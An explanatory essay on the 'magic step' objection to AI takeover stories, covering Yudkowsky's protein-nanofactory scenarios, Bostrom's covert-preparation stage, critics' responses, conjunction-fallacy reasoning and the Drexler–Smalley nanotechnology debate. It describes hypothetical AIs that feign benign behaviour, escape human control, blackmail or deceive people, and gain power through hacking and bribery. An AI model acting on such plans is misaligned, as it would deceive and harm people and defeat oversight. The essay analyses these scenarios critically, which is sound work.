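# The "magic step" objection to AI takeover stories and how scenario writers responded

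## What is the "magic step" objection to AI takeover stories?

The "magic step" objection is the complaint that a story about AI takeover assumes a crucial step instead of explaining it. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems come to control the world against the wishes of most people. Writers on AI risk have told stories about how this could happen since at least the 2000s, and some readers have raised the objection for almost as long. In the stories they criticize, the AI invents self-replicating machines in a week, or finds a way to make anyone obey, and the rest of the takeover is easy.

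"Magic step" is a label for an objection that critics word differently. One wrote of "less magical means", another of "gaps", and a third of "no plausible mechanism". They also draw different conclusions. Some think the danger is imaginary, while others are convinced that advanced AI is dangerous but want the people who warn about it to stop bringing up nanobots.

### The parts of a takeover story

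In *Set Sail For Fail?*, the blogger José Luis Ricón (2022) reduced the standard argument to three claims: people will build very capable, general AI systems; such a system will have goals that conflict with human survival, by design or by accident; and the system will win.

A story has to expand the last claim, which gives it five parts. First, there is a capable AI, often a superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Second, its goals conflict with ours. Third, it has some access to the world, such as an internet connection, money, or people who will run errands for it. Fourth, it turns that access into physical power over laboratories, factories and weapons. The fifth part is the outcome, which may be extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

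Most of the difficulty is in getting from access to physical power, because a program on a server can't physically move anything by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, describes the takeover risk as advanced AI that is "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". Ricón found that researchers had written a great deal about misalignment but little about how an AI would overpower humanity. He wrote that authors often just asserted that the AI would win and pointed to one of three capabilities: self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement (an AI repeatedly redesigns itself, getting better at it each time), or an ability to convince anyone of anything. Nanotechnology of this kind is the standard example of exotic technology, meaning technology that no one has built and whose feasibility experts dispute.

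### The stories that drew the objection

Nanotechnology got into these stories partly because the early writers moved in circles where it was a familiar subject. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* traces nearly all early discussion of superintelligence to futurist and transhumanist circles with a taste for science fiction. Molecular nanotechnology refers to proposed machines that build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Drexler (2018), the engineer who did most to popularise the idea, recalled that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that the reverse had since become true.

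The best-known takeover story comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argued that physics permits a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain and could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. To show how slow the outside world would seem to such a mind, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside only through mechanical arms that move at microns per second. People would put all their effort into getting faster arms, and the AI would likewise want faster tools. He thought molecular machines were the obvious candidate, since on Drexler's analysis they could perform over a million operations a second, and atoms supply them with ready-made parts.

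He then offered "one imaginable fast pathway". The AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs. It orders them by email from commercial laboratories, and pays, blackmails or fools somebody into mixing them when they arrive. The result is a crude molecular machine that accepts outside instructions. The AI uses it to build a better machine, which builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. All this might take about a week, which Yudkowsky estimated would be 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI. Afterwards it could "rewrite the solar system unopposed".

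Yudkowsky hedged the mail-order story more than its reputation suggests. Just before it, he warned that adding detail makes a prediction less probable but often makes it feel more so. Just after it, he guessed that with thousands of years to think he might find a better way, and admitted of the possibilities, "I do not know. I am not that smart." He also used the word "magic" himself, writing that a superintelligence has magic much as a human with a gun has magic to a wolf, which can understand neither the gun nor the work behind it. He conceded that the comparison "does not lend itself to making up detailed stories". He valued it as an engineering standard, by which an AI's design is wrong if the AI would hurt you given magic. For that purpose the story need not be likely, or even possible. Critics have reasonably judged it as an account of something that might happen.

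Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put more weight on secrecy. A reading-group summary from the same year, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out the four stages of his scenario. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then comes to drive most of its own improvement, and its intelligence explodes. Next, it prepares covertly, pretending to be nice while it makes a long-term plan and escapes human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The covert stage is meant to explain why nobody stops the AI in time.

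Bostrom also listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. If an AI had strategy and technology research on that scale, it would hardly matter which machines it built. The remaining question is whether anything could acquire such abilities. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the summary quotes, raised a related objection. Bostrom had pointed out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He also asked what would follow if a supercomputer stood to us as an elephant stands to a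 mouse, rather than as a man does.

In *Superintelligence FAQ*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) gave an extreme example of persuasion. He suggested that a superintelligence might skip language and discover a pattern of buzzes and hums that leaves anyone who hears it hypnotised and obedient. He introduced the idea with "More outlandishly" and said it "sounds kind of silly to me", but included it because nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions speculating about what humans could do. His other examples are tamer, and include demagogues who rose to power through oratory, an AI that spreads through computer networks, and the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made a fortune starting from a forum post. In 2022, Ricón chose the hum as one of two scenarios to represent a whole class of argument, and his quotation left out both of Alexander's hedges.

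The other was a newer version of the protein story. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, kept the emailed orders and the unwitting helper but gave the story a more vivid ending. In this version, the proteins form a crude first nanofactory, and later machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the planet, and kill everybody at the same moment. "Diamondoid" here means any very stiff diamond-like material, as it does in nanotechnology proposals, rather than the cage-shaped hydrocarbons that chemists call diamondoids.

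Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least what the example shows, and probably something better. Such arguments are easy to misread. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, the pseudonymous critic titotal (2023) summarised the view as the claim that an AI "will invent molecular nanotechnology" and kill everyone with it, which sounds more like a forecast than a minimum. But even as a minimum, the example supports the argument only if it would work. If nobody can build diamondoid bacteria, the argument needs a different example.

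### How critics put it

An early and unusually full statement of the objection came from a sympathetic materials scientist who posts as leplen on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. In 2013, leplen asked why molecular nanotechnology kept coming up in the forum's discussions of AI. Seeing "all the physics swept under the rug", wrote leplen (2013) in *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), "sets off every crackpot alarm I have". Building molecular machines seemed to leplen about as hard as making chosen Lego structures by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded.

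The post is at least as much about credibility as about physics. Leplen considered replicating nanomachines less probable than superhuman AI, thought that tying the two together made the more likely idea look worse, and was nervous about showing the literature to colleagues. Yet leplen had no doubt that an AI smarter than humans could take over the planet "via less magical means", by manipulating people, rigging elections and out-planning its opponents. One commenter who agreed called the nanotechnology "needlessly science-fictional".

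In 2014 MIRI asked LessWrong readers to suggest other mechanisms in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. One commenter wanted the level of technology stated first, along with the AI's motives and its needs for energy and hardware. "Otherwise," the commenter wrote, "it's just an underpants gnomes kind of a story." In the cartoon *South Park*, the gnomes' business plan begins with collecting underpants and ends with profit, with only a question mark in between. Another commenter offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI earns money by doing arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes humans with slide rules, and ends up running the world. The point is that technology good enough to produce that AI would also give other people ordinary calculating machines, so the story works only if the AI alone has advanced tools.

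Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk and governance, made a broader complaint in 2019, in remarks that Ricón quotes at length. He said that arguments for AI catastrophe often relied on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" such as optimisation power, and on toy scenarios that were hard to connect to anything recognisably plausible. Many of the scenarios involved massive jumps in the abilities of a single system, and he thought it unclear whether to expect such jumps. He thought that many AI researchers, perhaps most, were unconvinced by summaries of the arguments, and that their reaction deserved some weight. He also criticised the sceptics, saying that plenty of people had been dismissive but hardly any experts had written out point by point where they disagreed.

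By 2023, chatbots were in wide use and the objection had a much larger audience. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the causal story from the next big training run to the death of all life "still has a few too many gaps" for him to fill in. The professional sceptic Michael Shermer said he had read the pessimists and saw no pathway from AI to extinction. The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that there was "no plausible mechanism" by which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could end humanity.

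These statements are not equally strong. Aaronson described gaps in his own picture but did not claim that nothing could fill them. Smith was writing about the chatbots of early 2023, and takeover stories concern far more capable systems, so he could have been right about the chatbots without refuting the stories. The shorter versions by Shermer and Smith also leave out leplen's distinction, so their readers would not learn from them that someone can reject the nanobots and still expect the takeover.

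### Impossible, too fast, or blank

A critic who calls a step magic may mean that it is physically impossible, that it is possible but could not happen nearly so quickly, or that the storyteller has not explained how it happens. People often treat these complaints as one, and the mail-order story makes this easy to do because each complaint can be raised against a different part of it.

One version of the objection is that the machines in the story are physically impossible. This would be the most damaging version if someone could prove it, because no amount of intelligence would help. Leplen came close to making it but wavered, writing of molecular nanotechnology "I don't doubt that it can be done" and, a few lines later, that it was not clear this was even possible. Later advances can also undermine such claims. Yudkowsky recalled in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence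 could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. He noted drily that he heard this less after AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a fair reply to one doubt about the first step, but it doesn't address the later steps.

The complaint about speed is that the machines, even if possible, would take decades of failed experiments in full view of other people, not a week. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such machines are possible because algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that copy themselves in less than a day. It treats how long it would take to invent and perfect an artificial counterpart as "a separate question". On that question, it argues that a superintelligence running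 on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that the need for physical tests would probably not hold it back much.

At that speed a week contains about 190 years of thought, compared with 19,500 in the earlier story. The 2008 story also relied on laboratories that advertised delivery within 72 hours, so a week allows two orders and perhaps the start of a third. The AI would have to get an entirely new kind of machine working in two or three attempts. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that long enough thinking can replace trial and error, and that once the first fast machine exists, later experiments run at molecular speed. The real disagreement is over whether thinking can replace that much experiment, and someone could take either side while accepting everything the supplement says about algae.

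The gnomes and Aaronson's "gaps" are both versions of the complaint about blanks. In the mail-order story, the blank comes at the end, where crude systems build "more sophisticated systems, which construct still more sophisticated systems", with no explanation of how. The usual defence, called Vingean uncertainty after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is that we should expect blanks when a lesser mind describes the plans of a greater one. We can be sure that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a person in the tenth century who tried to list ways of cooling a room would never have listed an air conditioner.

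Ricón accepted this as a reason for caution but rejected the strong version. He argued that the air conditioner depends on physics nobody knew in the tenth century, whereas people now roughly know the laws of physics, so the broad steps of a takeover should be foreseeable even if the details are not. The comparison with Go is also weaker than it looks, because confidence in AlphaGo comes from a fixed board, known rules and a record of won games, and there is no such record for takeovers. Still, the critic has not refuted the story, since a missing step is a reason for lower confidence but not evidence that no step could work. The storyteller can fill in the missing step, but each added detail gives critics something else to call impossible or too fast.

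## Why can one doubtful step discredit a whole story?

One doubtful step can discredit a whole story partly because the probabilities of the steps multiply. In a conjunctive story every step has to happen, so the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. If a reader gives each step of a five-step takeover story 80%, the whole story has a probability of about 33%. Suppose the reader then learns that the fourth step, in which the AI gains physical power, depends on self-replicating nanomachines, and lowers that step to 2%. The other four steps still multiply to about 41%, but the probability of the whole story falls to about 0.8%, even though the reader hasn't changed their mind about whether people will build very capable AI or whether its goals will conflict with ours.

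The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a well-known estimate of AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of premises this way. The result depends a good deal on how many steps the story is divided into. Ten steps at 80% each give only about 11%, so smaller steps should each get a higher probability.

The storyteller's natural reply is that the AI could get physical power without nanomachines. That makes the fourth step disjunctive, meaning that only one of several routes has to work. If there are five routes with a 20% chance each, and they are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five fail is 33%. That leaves a 67% chance that at least one works, which raises the probability of the whole story to about 27.5%. Much of that increase depends on giving each route a 20% chance. Five independent routes as doubtful as the nanomachines,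 at 2% each, would raise the total only to about 4%, so a long list of far-fetched routes adds little to a story's probability.

The more serious problem is the assumption that the routes are independent. Suppose all five require the AI to prepare for months without anyone noticing and stopping it, and the reader gives this a 25% chance. If the AI does stay hidden, each route has an 80% chance of working. Each route alone still has a 20% chance (25% of 80%), as before. But the chance that at least one works is now just under 25% instead of 67%, and the probability of the whole story is about 10%. Fifty more routes wouldn't help, because they would all fail together if somebody noticed. If the reader gives the AI only a 2% chance of staying hidden, the probability of the whole story is back to 0.8%, however many routes the writer can name.

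A substitute also has to do the same job as the step it replaces. The nanomachines in Yudkowsky's stories both remove the opposition and give the AI its own means of production. A substitute that only removed people would leave the AI with power stations and chip factories that nobody maintains.

So the reply "if not nanobots, then something else" works against critics like leplen, who doubted the nanomachines but expected a superhuman AI to win by politics anyway. It doesn't answer a critic whose real doubt is about something every substitute needs.

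### When detail makes a story feel likelier

Most readers don't judge a story by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which breaks the simplest rule for combining probabilities. Its best-known problem described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

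Perhaps some of the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To rule this out, the psychologists told another 75 students that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When they asked 60 students which of the two they would rather bet on, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, even though that bet can't have a better chance of winning.

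Their experiments on forecasting are closer to takeover stories. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although that scenario required an invasion as well as the suspension. In a similar experiment, 245 students estimated the probability of a flood in North America that would drown more than a thousand people. They gave it 2.2%, but 3.1% if the question said that an earthquake in California would cause it.

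Yudkowsky discussed the Istanbul result in a post called *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he pointed out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter statement to exclude an invasion. He repeated the point about added detail that he had made with the mail-order story. He also invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds, which is also a fair test of his own story about diamondoid bacteria.

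Not every detail has this effect. In another experiment, 171 students read about a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and ranked what the police might find out about him by how likely it was. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% did. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a cause or motive tends to make an event seem more likely when it explains the event reasonably well, seems fairly likely, and wouldn't have occurred to people at once.

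Self-replicating nanomachines would explain how an AI gets physical power, and most people wouldn't think of them at once. Whether they seem fairly likely in themselves depends on the reader. A detail that doesn't fit can make a story seem less probable. Another of the problems described Bill as unimaginative and rather lifeless, and people thought it less probable that he was "bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" than either half alone. The same nanomachines could therefore make a takeover feel likelier to one reader and sillier to another. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments dealt with diplomats, floods and suspects, and the psychologists chose problems that would bring out the error.

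Added detail can make a story seem more likely to experts as well as to the public. When 103 hospital doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, they put a common symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone in 91% of direct comparisons. The difference between leplen and more receptive readers was probably that leplen knew enough about materials for the detail to look wrong.

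Statistical training and different wording both reduced the error. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it in one version of the Linda problem, compared with 82% of students without that training. When students were asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher number for the second question. That fell to 25% when they were asked how many men out of a hundred. A writer could similarly ask in how many of a hundred futures with a superintelligence it takes over, and in how many of those hundred it takes over with nanomachines.

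Tversky and Kahneman also warned that judging probability by scenarios favours a chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. Readers may therefore overrate a particular takeover story, while underrating both the chance that one of many other routes would work and the chance that something would go wrong with the AI's plan. Tversky and Kahneman did allow that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, which is roughly the purpose of a lower-bound argument. For that purpose, the scenario can be improbable but must be possible.

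### When one wrong detail costs the author the reader's trust

A reader who finds a mistake in one step of a story may come to doubt the other steps too. Suppose the reader initially thinks the writer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that careful writers get a checkable detail wrong one time in ten, while careless ones do so half the time. After finding a mistake, the reader should lower the chance that this writer is careful from 50% to about 17%. Now suppose the story has four other steps, each with an 80% chance of being right if the writer is careful and a 40% chance if the writer is careless. The chance that all four are right falls from 22% to 9%, even before the reader counts the mistaken step. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that it can be reasonable to doubt a claim about AI goals because of an error about chemistry.

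The reasoning holds only for steps that the reader has to take on trust. A reader who can examine the argument about goals directly should do so, and the chemistry is then irrelevant to it. But few readers can examine every step, and many seem to stop at the first thing that strikes them as absurd. *Set Sail For Fail?* gives implausible "sci-fi" elements as a common reason people don't take AI risk seriously. Ricón noted that he didn't mean impossible elements, since many ordinary inventions were once science fiction.

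The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), described the same thing happening to a whole type of story. Many people find it implausible that an AI would escape human control, so they also reject every other way in which superintelligence might endanger humanity. He thought this a mistake because he saw the basic danger as the power such systems would confer, whether machines or people end up using it. Nielsen complained of sceptics who look for minor holes to justify dismissal, but he also said that much of the writing on the subject is overconfident, contains outright holes, and may confuse plausible fiction with fact. If so, readers who grow suspicious after one bad step have probably seen such flaws before.

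### Are readers unable to imagine it, or unwilling to believe it?

Philosophers of fiction study another way a reader can balk at a story, called imaginative resistance, in which the reader is unwilling or unable to imagine what they are meant to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* traces the idea to a 1757 essay by David Hume. Hume could put up with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring. But he objected when a poet described vicious behaviour without condemning it, writing, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments".

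The usual modern example is a story stating that a woman called Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl. Readers who have accepted flying cars and talking mice won't accept this, and philosophers disagree about why. Walton (1994), in *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality*, suspected that readers can't accept it. Whether an act is right depends on the ordinary facts about it, and Walton thought we may be unable to imagine it depending on them in a different way than we believe it does.

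Tamar Szabó Gendler replied in 2000 that readers are unwilling, rather than unable, to imagine that the moral claim about Giselda is true. She wrote a story in which twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and argued that readers can follow it by attending to one part at a time. If people can imagine a contradiction, impossibility can't be what stops them with Giselda. In her account, readers of realistic fiction use facts about the real world to fill gaps in the story, and they also learn facts from it. A novel set in a hospital, for example, might teach them some medicine. In the Giselda story, readers feel that the author wants them to apply a moral view to the real world, and they decline. They then take the sentence as the narrator's opinion instead of a fact about the story.

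Weatherson (2004), in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, offered a more general rule. If a claim can only be true because of more basic facts, and the facts given in the story don't support it, the author can't make it true just by stating it. In one of his examples, a driver shoots a couple who are arguing in the fast lane and holding up traffic, and the story ends with the claim that he did the right thing. The facts already given don't support that claim. The rule isn't limited to morality. *Imaginative resistance without conflict*, a paper by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, notes that Weatherson found the same resistance to claims about beauty, mental states and even shapes.

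Takeover stories fit this rather badly. Readers can easily imagine spaceships and time travel, and there is no obvious reason why tiny machines should be harder. Critics of the diamondoid bacteria can describe in some detail what they don't believe in, and would probably agree that the AI builds its machines and wins within Yudkowsky's story. Even a story that leaves the step blank differs from Weatherson's cases, in which the author supplies basic facts that conflict with what the story claims. A blank step is only missing facts, which somebody might still supply.

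Two other ideas from the same debate fit takeover stories more closely. Kathleen Stock argues that readers of some novels, such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, are meant to accept that if the events were real, a certain moral judgement would be true. Readers who don't accept this can still imagine the events, but the judgement conflicts with something they already believe. Readers of a takeover story are similarly meant to accept that if people built an AI like the one described, it could do what it does in the story. A chemist who disagrees is rejecting a claim about the real world. Bradford Skow argues that readers of the Giselda story stop trusting the author to tell them what is right in it, because the reason the author offers is itself strong evidence that Giselda did wrong.

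More vivid writing might help readers who can't imagine the step, but readers who can imagine it and don't believe it need evidence. Vivid writing may just make them feel that someone is selling them something.

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock used a questionnaire in four experiments to measure readers' absorption in a story, or "transportation". Readers who became more absorbed ended up with beliefs closer to those the story implied. In the second experiment, with 69 readers, the more absorbed ones also found fewer false notes when asked to look for them. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

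Rick Busselle and Helena Bilandzic (2008), in *Fictionality and Perceived Realism in Experiencing Stories*, proposed a model of what interrupts people's absorption in a story. On their account, people usually start checking whether a story is realistic only when something in it clashes with the story's own logic or with the outside world, allowing for the kind of story it is. A spaceship in a space adventure doesn't clash, but a nanofactory in a list of reasons to expect catastrophe may well, because the reader is holding the list to the standards of a forecast.

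If that is right, a reader jolted out of a takeover story by the nanofactory begins to inspect it, and may notice problems with other steps that they would otherwise have missed. The evidence for this sequence is indirect. The result about false notes is a correlation, and noticing false notes could equally be what kept some readers from becoming absorbed. The fourth experiment is better evidence about belief, because its instructions reduced absorption and readers' agreement with the story fell as well. The jolted reader's reaction isn't irrational, since an absorbed reader is in a worse position to judge whether something could really happen.

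### Why writers leave the step blank

Some writers have still declined to fill every gap with something believable, and the oldest of their reasons comes from fiction. Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

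Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that played better than they did. They still knew it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win.

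A thought experiment on Arbital is meant to show why this isn't paradoxical. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. You have the same expectations for each program's next move, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and might hope to beat RandomBlue. An odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while an odd move from Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed.

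The argument fails in very simple, closed situations. Nobody plays noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, because people already know the best moves. Another limit matters more for takeover stories, which is that being better at choosing moves helps only if a winning move exists. Deep Blue would lose to a competent amateur if it had to start with only its king. Critics of the magic step are often asking whether the AI has a winning move at all.

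Besides arguing that people roughly know the laws of physics, Ricón doubted that strange and effective moves turn up in the real world as they do in systems with strict rules that a computer can simulate, such as games and software. He agreed that they exist in those systems, and gave the example of an attack on phones that built a working computer out of the features of an old image format. But the real world is noisy, he argued, and even a vastly superior intelligence can't do better than a person at calling a fair coin. He quoted an imaginary plan in which an AI throws cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room and, some days and several surprising accidents later, a civil war breaks out in Brazil. He was very sceptical that anything could model the world well enough to do that.

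Ricón also listed the broad steps that he thought people could foresee. The AI would gather resources and protect itself. At first it would act over the internet, most likely by hacking, bribery and impersonation, and eventually it would have to give orders to people and perhaps build robots. This list seems right, and it means that a writer can't excuse every gap by pointing to the AI's superior intelligence. But its only description of most of the steps between access and physical power is "perhaps build robots", and the critics wanted those steps explained.

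Writers may also stay silent because they think many routes could work and don't want the argument to depend on one of them. Readers tend to treat an example as the whole case and stop once they have refuted it. Silence avoids this problem, but it also keeps readers from seeing whether the routes are independent or would all fail together.

The last reason is that a detailed, believable account of how AI could cause extinction would be dangerous. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that giving such an account is the most direct way to argue for the risk, but that any progress towards one would itself create risk. An AI investor had complained to him that the pessimists "never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". Nielsen sympathised, but thought the vagueness was "something to celebrate and preserve".

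This kind of silence has precedents. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen recalled that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design too simple for him to be willing to explain. McPhee published the remark, and at least two people began working out designs of their own. The story supports Taylor's caution and suggests that he should have said even less. His refusal to explain was believable because he had designed bombs that worked. Nobody has a comparable record with AI takeovers, so a reader can't tell a writer who is withholding a mechanism from one who doesn't have one. Nielsen conceded something close to this when he said that the obstacles to arguing about the risk would be the same if the fears were "total baloney".

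He also argued that writers who do speak up face a difficulty, because any path to extinction that we can describe in detail by definition doesn't require superhuman intelligence. This goes slightly too far, since a person can describe a plan without being able to carry it out, such as one that calls for ten thousand experts who never sleep and never disagree. But the argument holds for the idea behind the plan. If a human writer thought of it, human defenders can think about it too, and a critic may ask why the story needs a superintelligence.

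In his talk, Nielsen showed what happens when someone fills in the missing steps of a scenario. He described a doomsday cult using an AI to make a pathogen, then answered objections as they came up: the AI's safeguards might hold, such a pathogen might not be possible, the AI might add nothing to an ordinary search of the literature, and people who want to end the world might not exist. Each answer added material that somebody could dispute. The objection he rated most highly was that laws, screening and intelligence agencies would stop the attack even if the scenario was right about the biology and the psychology.

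The investor and many others will see magic if the writer leaves the step blank. But once the writer names a specific mechanism, readers who know the subject can attack it, and some of them will then discard the rest of the story too. A named mechanism at least lets people check whether it would work.

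## Is diamondoid nanotechnology a real possibility or a leap?

Nobody has built even a simple diamondoid machine or proved that such machines are impossible. Yudkowsky's stories work only if the machines are both possible and quick to invent, but scientists have argued mostly about whether they are possible.

### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them bump into each other at random. Drexler proposed using tiny machinery to bring the ingredients together at a chosen spot, a method called mechanosynthesis. A tool carries one or more atoms to a workpiece, brings them close enough to bond, and pulls away without them. Repeating this many times would build a part in which every atom sits where the designer wanted it.

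Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* describes a desktop factory that would work this way. Conveyors would carry parts, arms of various sizes would join small parts into bigger ones, and the products could include more factories. The small machinery would also be fast, because a moving part scaled down by a factor of a million can repeat its motion about a million times as often. The factory's output per kilogram rises by the same factor. Drexler calculated that positioned molecules could react millions of times a second and fail about as rarely as computer switches.

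Richard Smalley, who won a 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-like carbon molecules, thought it was physically impossible for a machine to build materials atom by atom. In a 2001 article, he argued that controlling a reaction requires controlling every atom near it. He said the machine's "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space because they are made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

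*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains the four letters of their debate. Drexler replied that his designs did not use the "fingers" Smalley had objected to. They position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, much as enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells) do without fingers. Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and that living things can't make steel or a crystal of silicon. He concluded that a machine working in water could build little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and that one working without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

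Drexler chose the dry machine and wrote that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should change the conditions or aim for a different product. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Neither man won the debate. Smalley's objection about fingers was to something Drexler hadn't proposed, and in his last letter he wrongly took Drexler's failure to give a working strategy as silent agreement. But Smalley's short list was a fair challenge, and Drexler answered it with theory. A year later, the magazine The New Atlantis judged that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. That may be true, but an untested proposal can go unrefuted for a long time.

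In 2006, reviewers for the US National Research Council found calculations of how efficient molecular manufacturing systems could be, but no experimental results that would let them predict whether anyone could manufacture things this way. They recommended doing experiments to find out.

The dispute was also about a different machine from the one in Yudkowsky's story. Drexler had warned in 1986 that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth, but by 2003 he wrote that his nanofactories contained "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes an appliance that takes in natural gas or acetylene and needs electricity and cooling. "Diamondoid bacteria" would have to live outdoors on sunlight and air. A working nanofactory might be able to build them, but somebody would still have to design them to copy themselves without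 a factory.

### What happened when people tried

The Nanofactory Collaboration grew out of work that the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle began in 2000. Much of the 2023 post by titotal, a computational physicist who simulates materials at the nanoscale, covers its history. The members planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then build complex structures under computer control, run huge numbers of assembly lines in parallel, and finally build a factory that could build another. They expected to finish everything but the factory by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. The timetable depended on funding that the group never received. It valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year up to 2007 and $0.8 million a year for the next three years, when it wanted between $1 million and $5 million.

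To show what the research was like, titotal went through one simulation in detail, in which a tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then be pulled away. Titotal compared working at this scale to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand off. The simulated tool held the carbon pair with two atoms of either germanium or silicon. Attaching the pair to the diamond was easy because it released about 3 electronvolts of energy (breaking a carbon–carbon bond takes roughly 4). Removing the tool took about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical pull can supply. But a pull can break the bonds on either side of the pair, and separating the pair from the diamond took slightly less energy than separating it from the tool. The germanium tool failed to deposit its pair in four runs out of five, and the silicon tool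 failed in every run.

A later paper reported a more advanced simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time. It seemed very odd to titotal that the atoms would always end up in the higher-energy arrangement, but titotal didn't know the method well enough to say it was wrong. The exact quantum equations are too hard to solve for systems like this, so every simulation relies on approximations, and these two gave success rates of 20% and 100% for placing two atoms. The disagreement matters for takeover stories whichever simulation was right, because an AI that skipped the experiment would have to know which one to believe.

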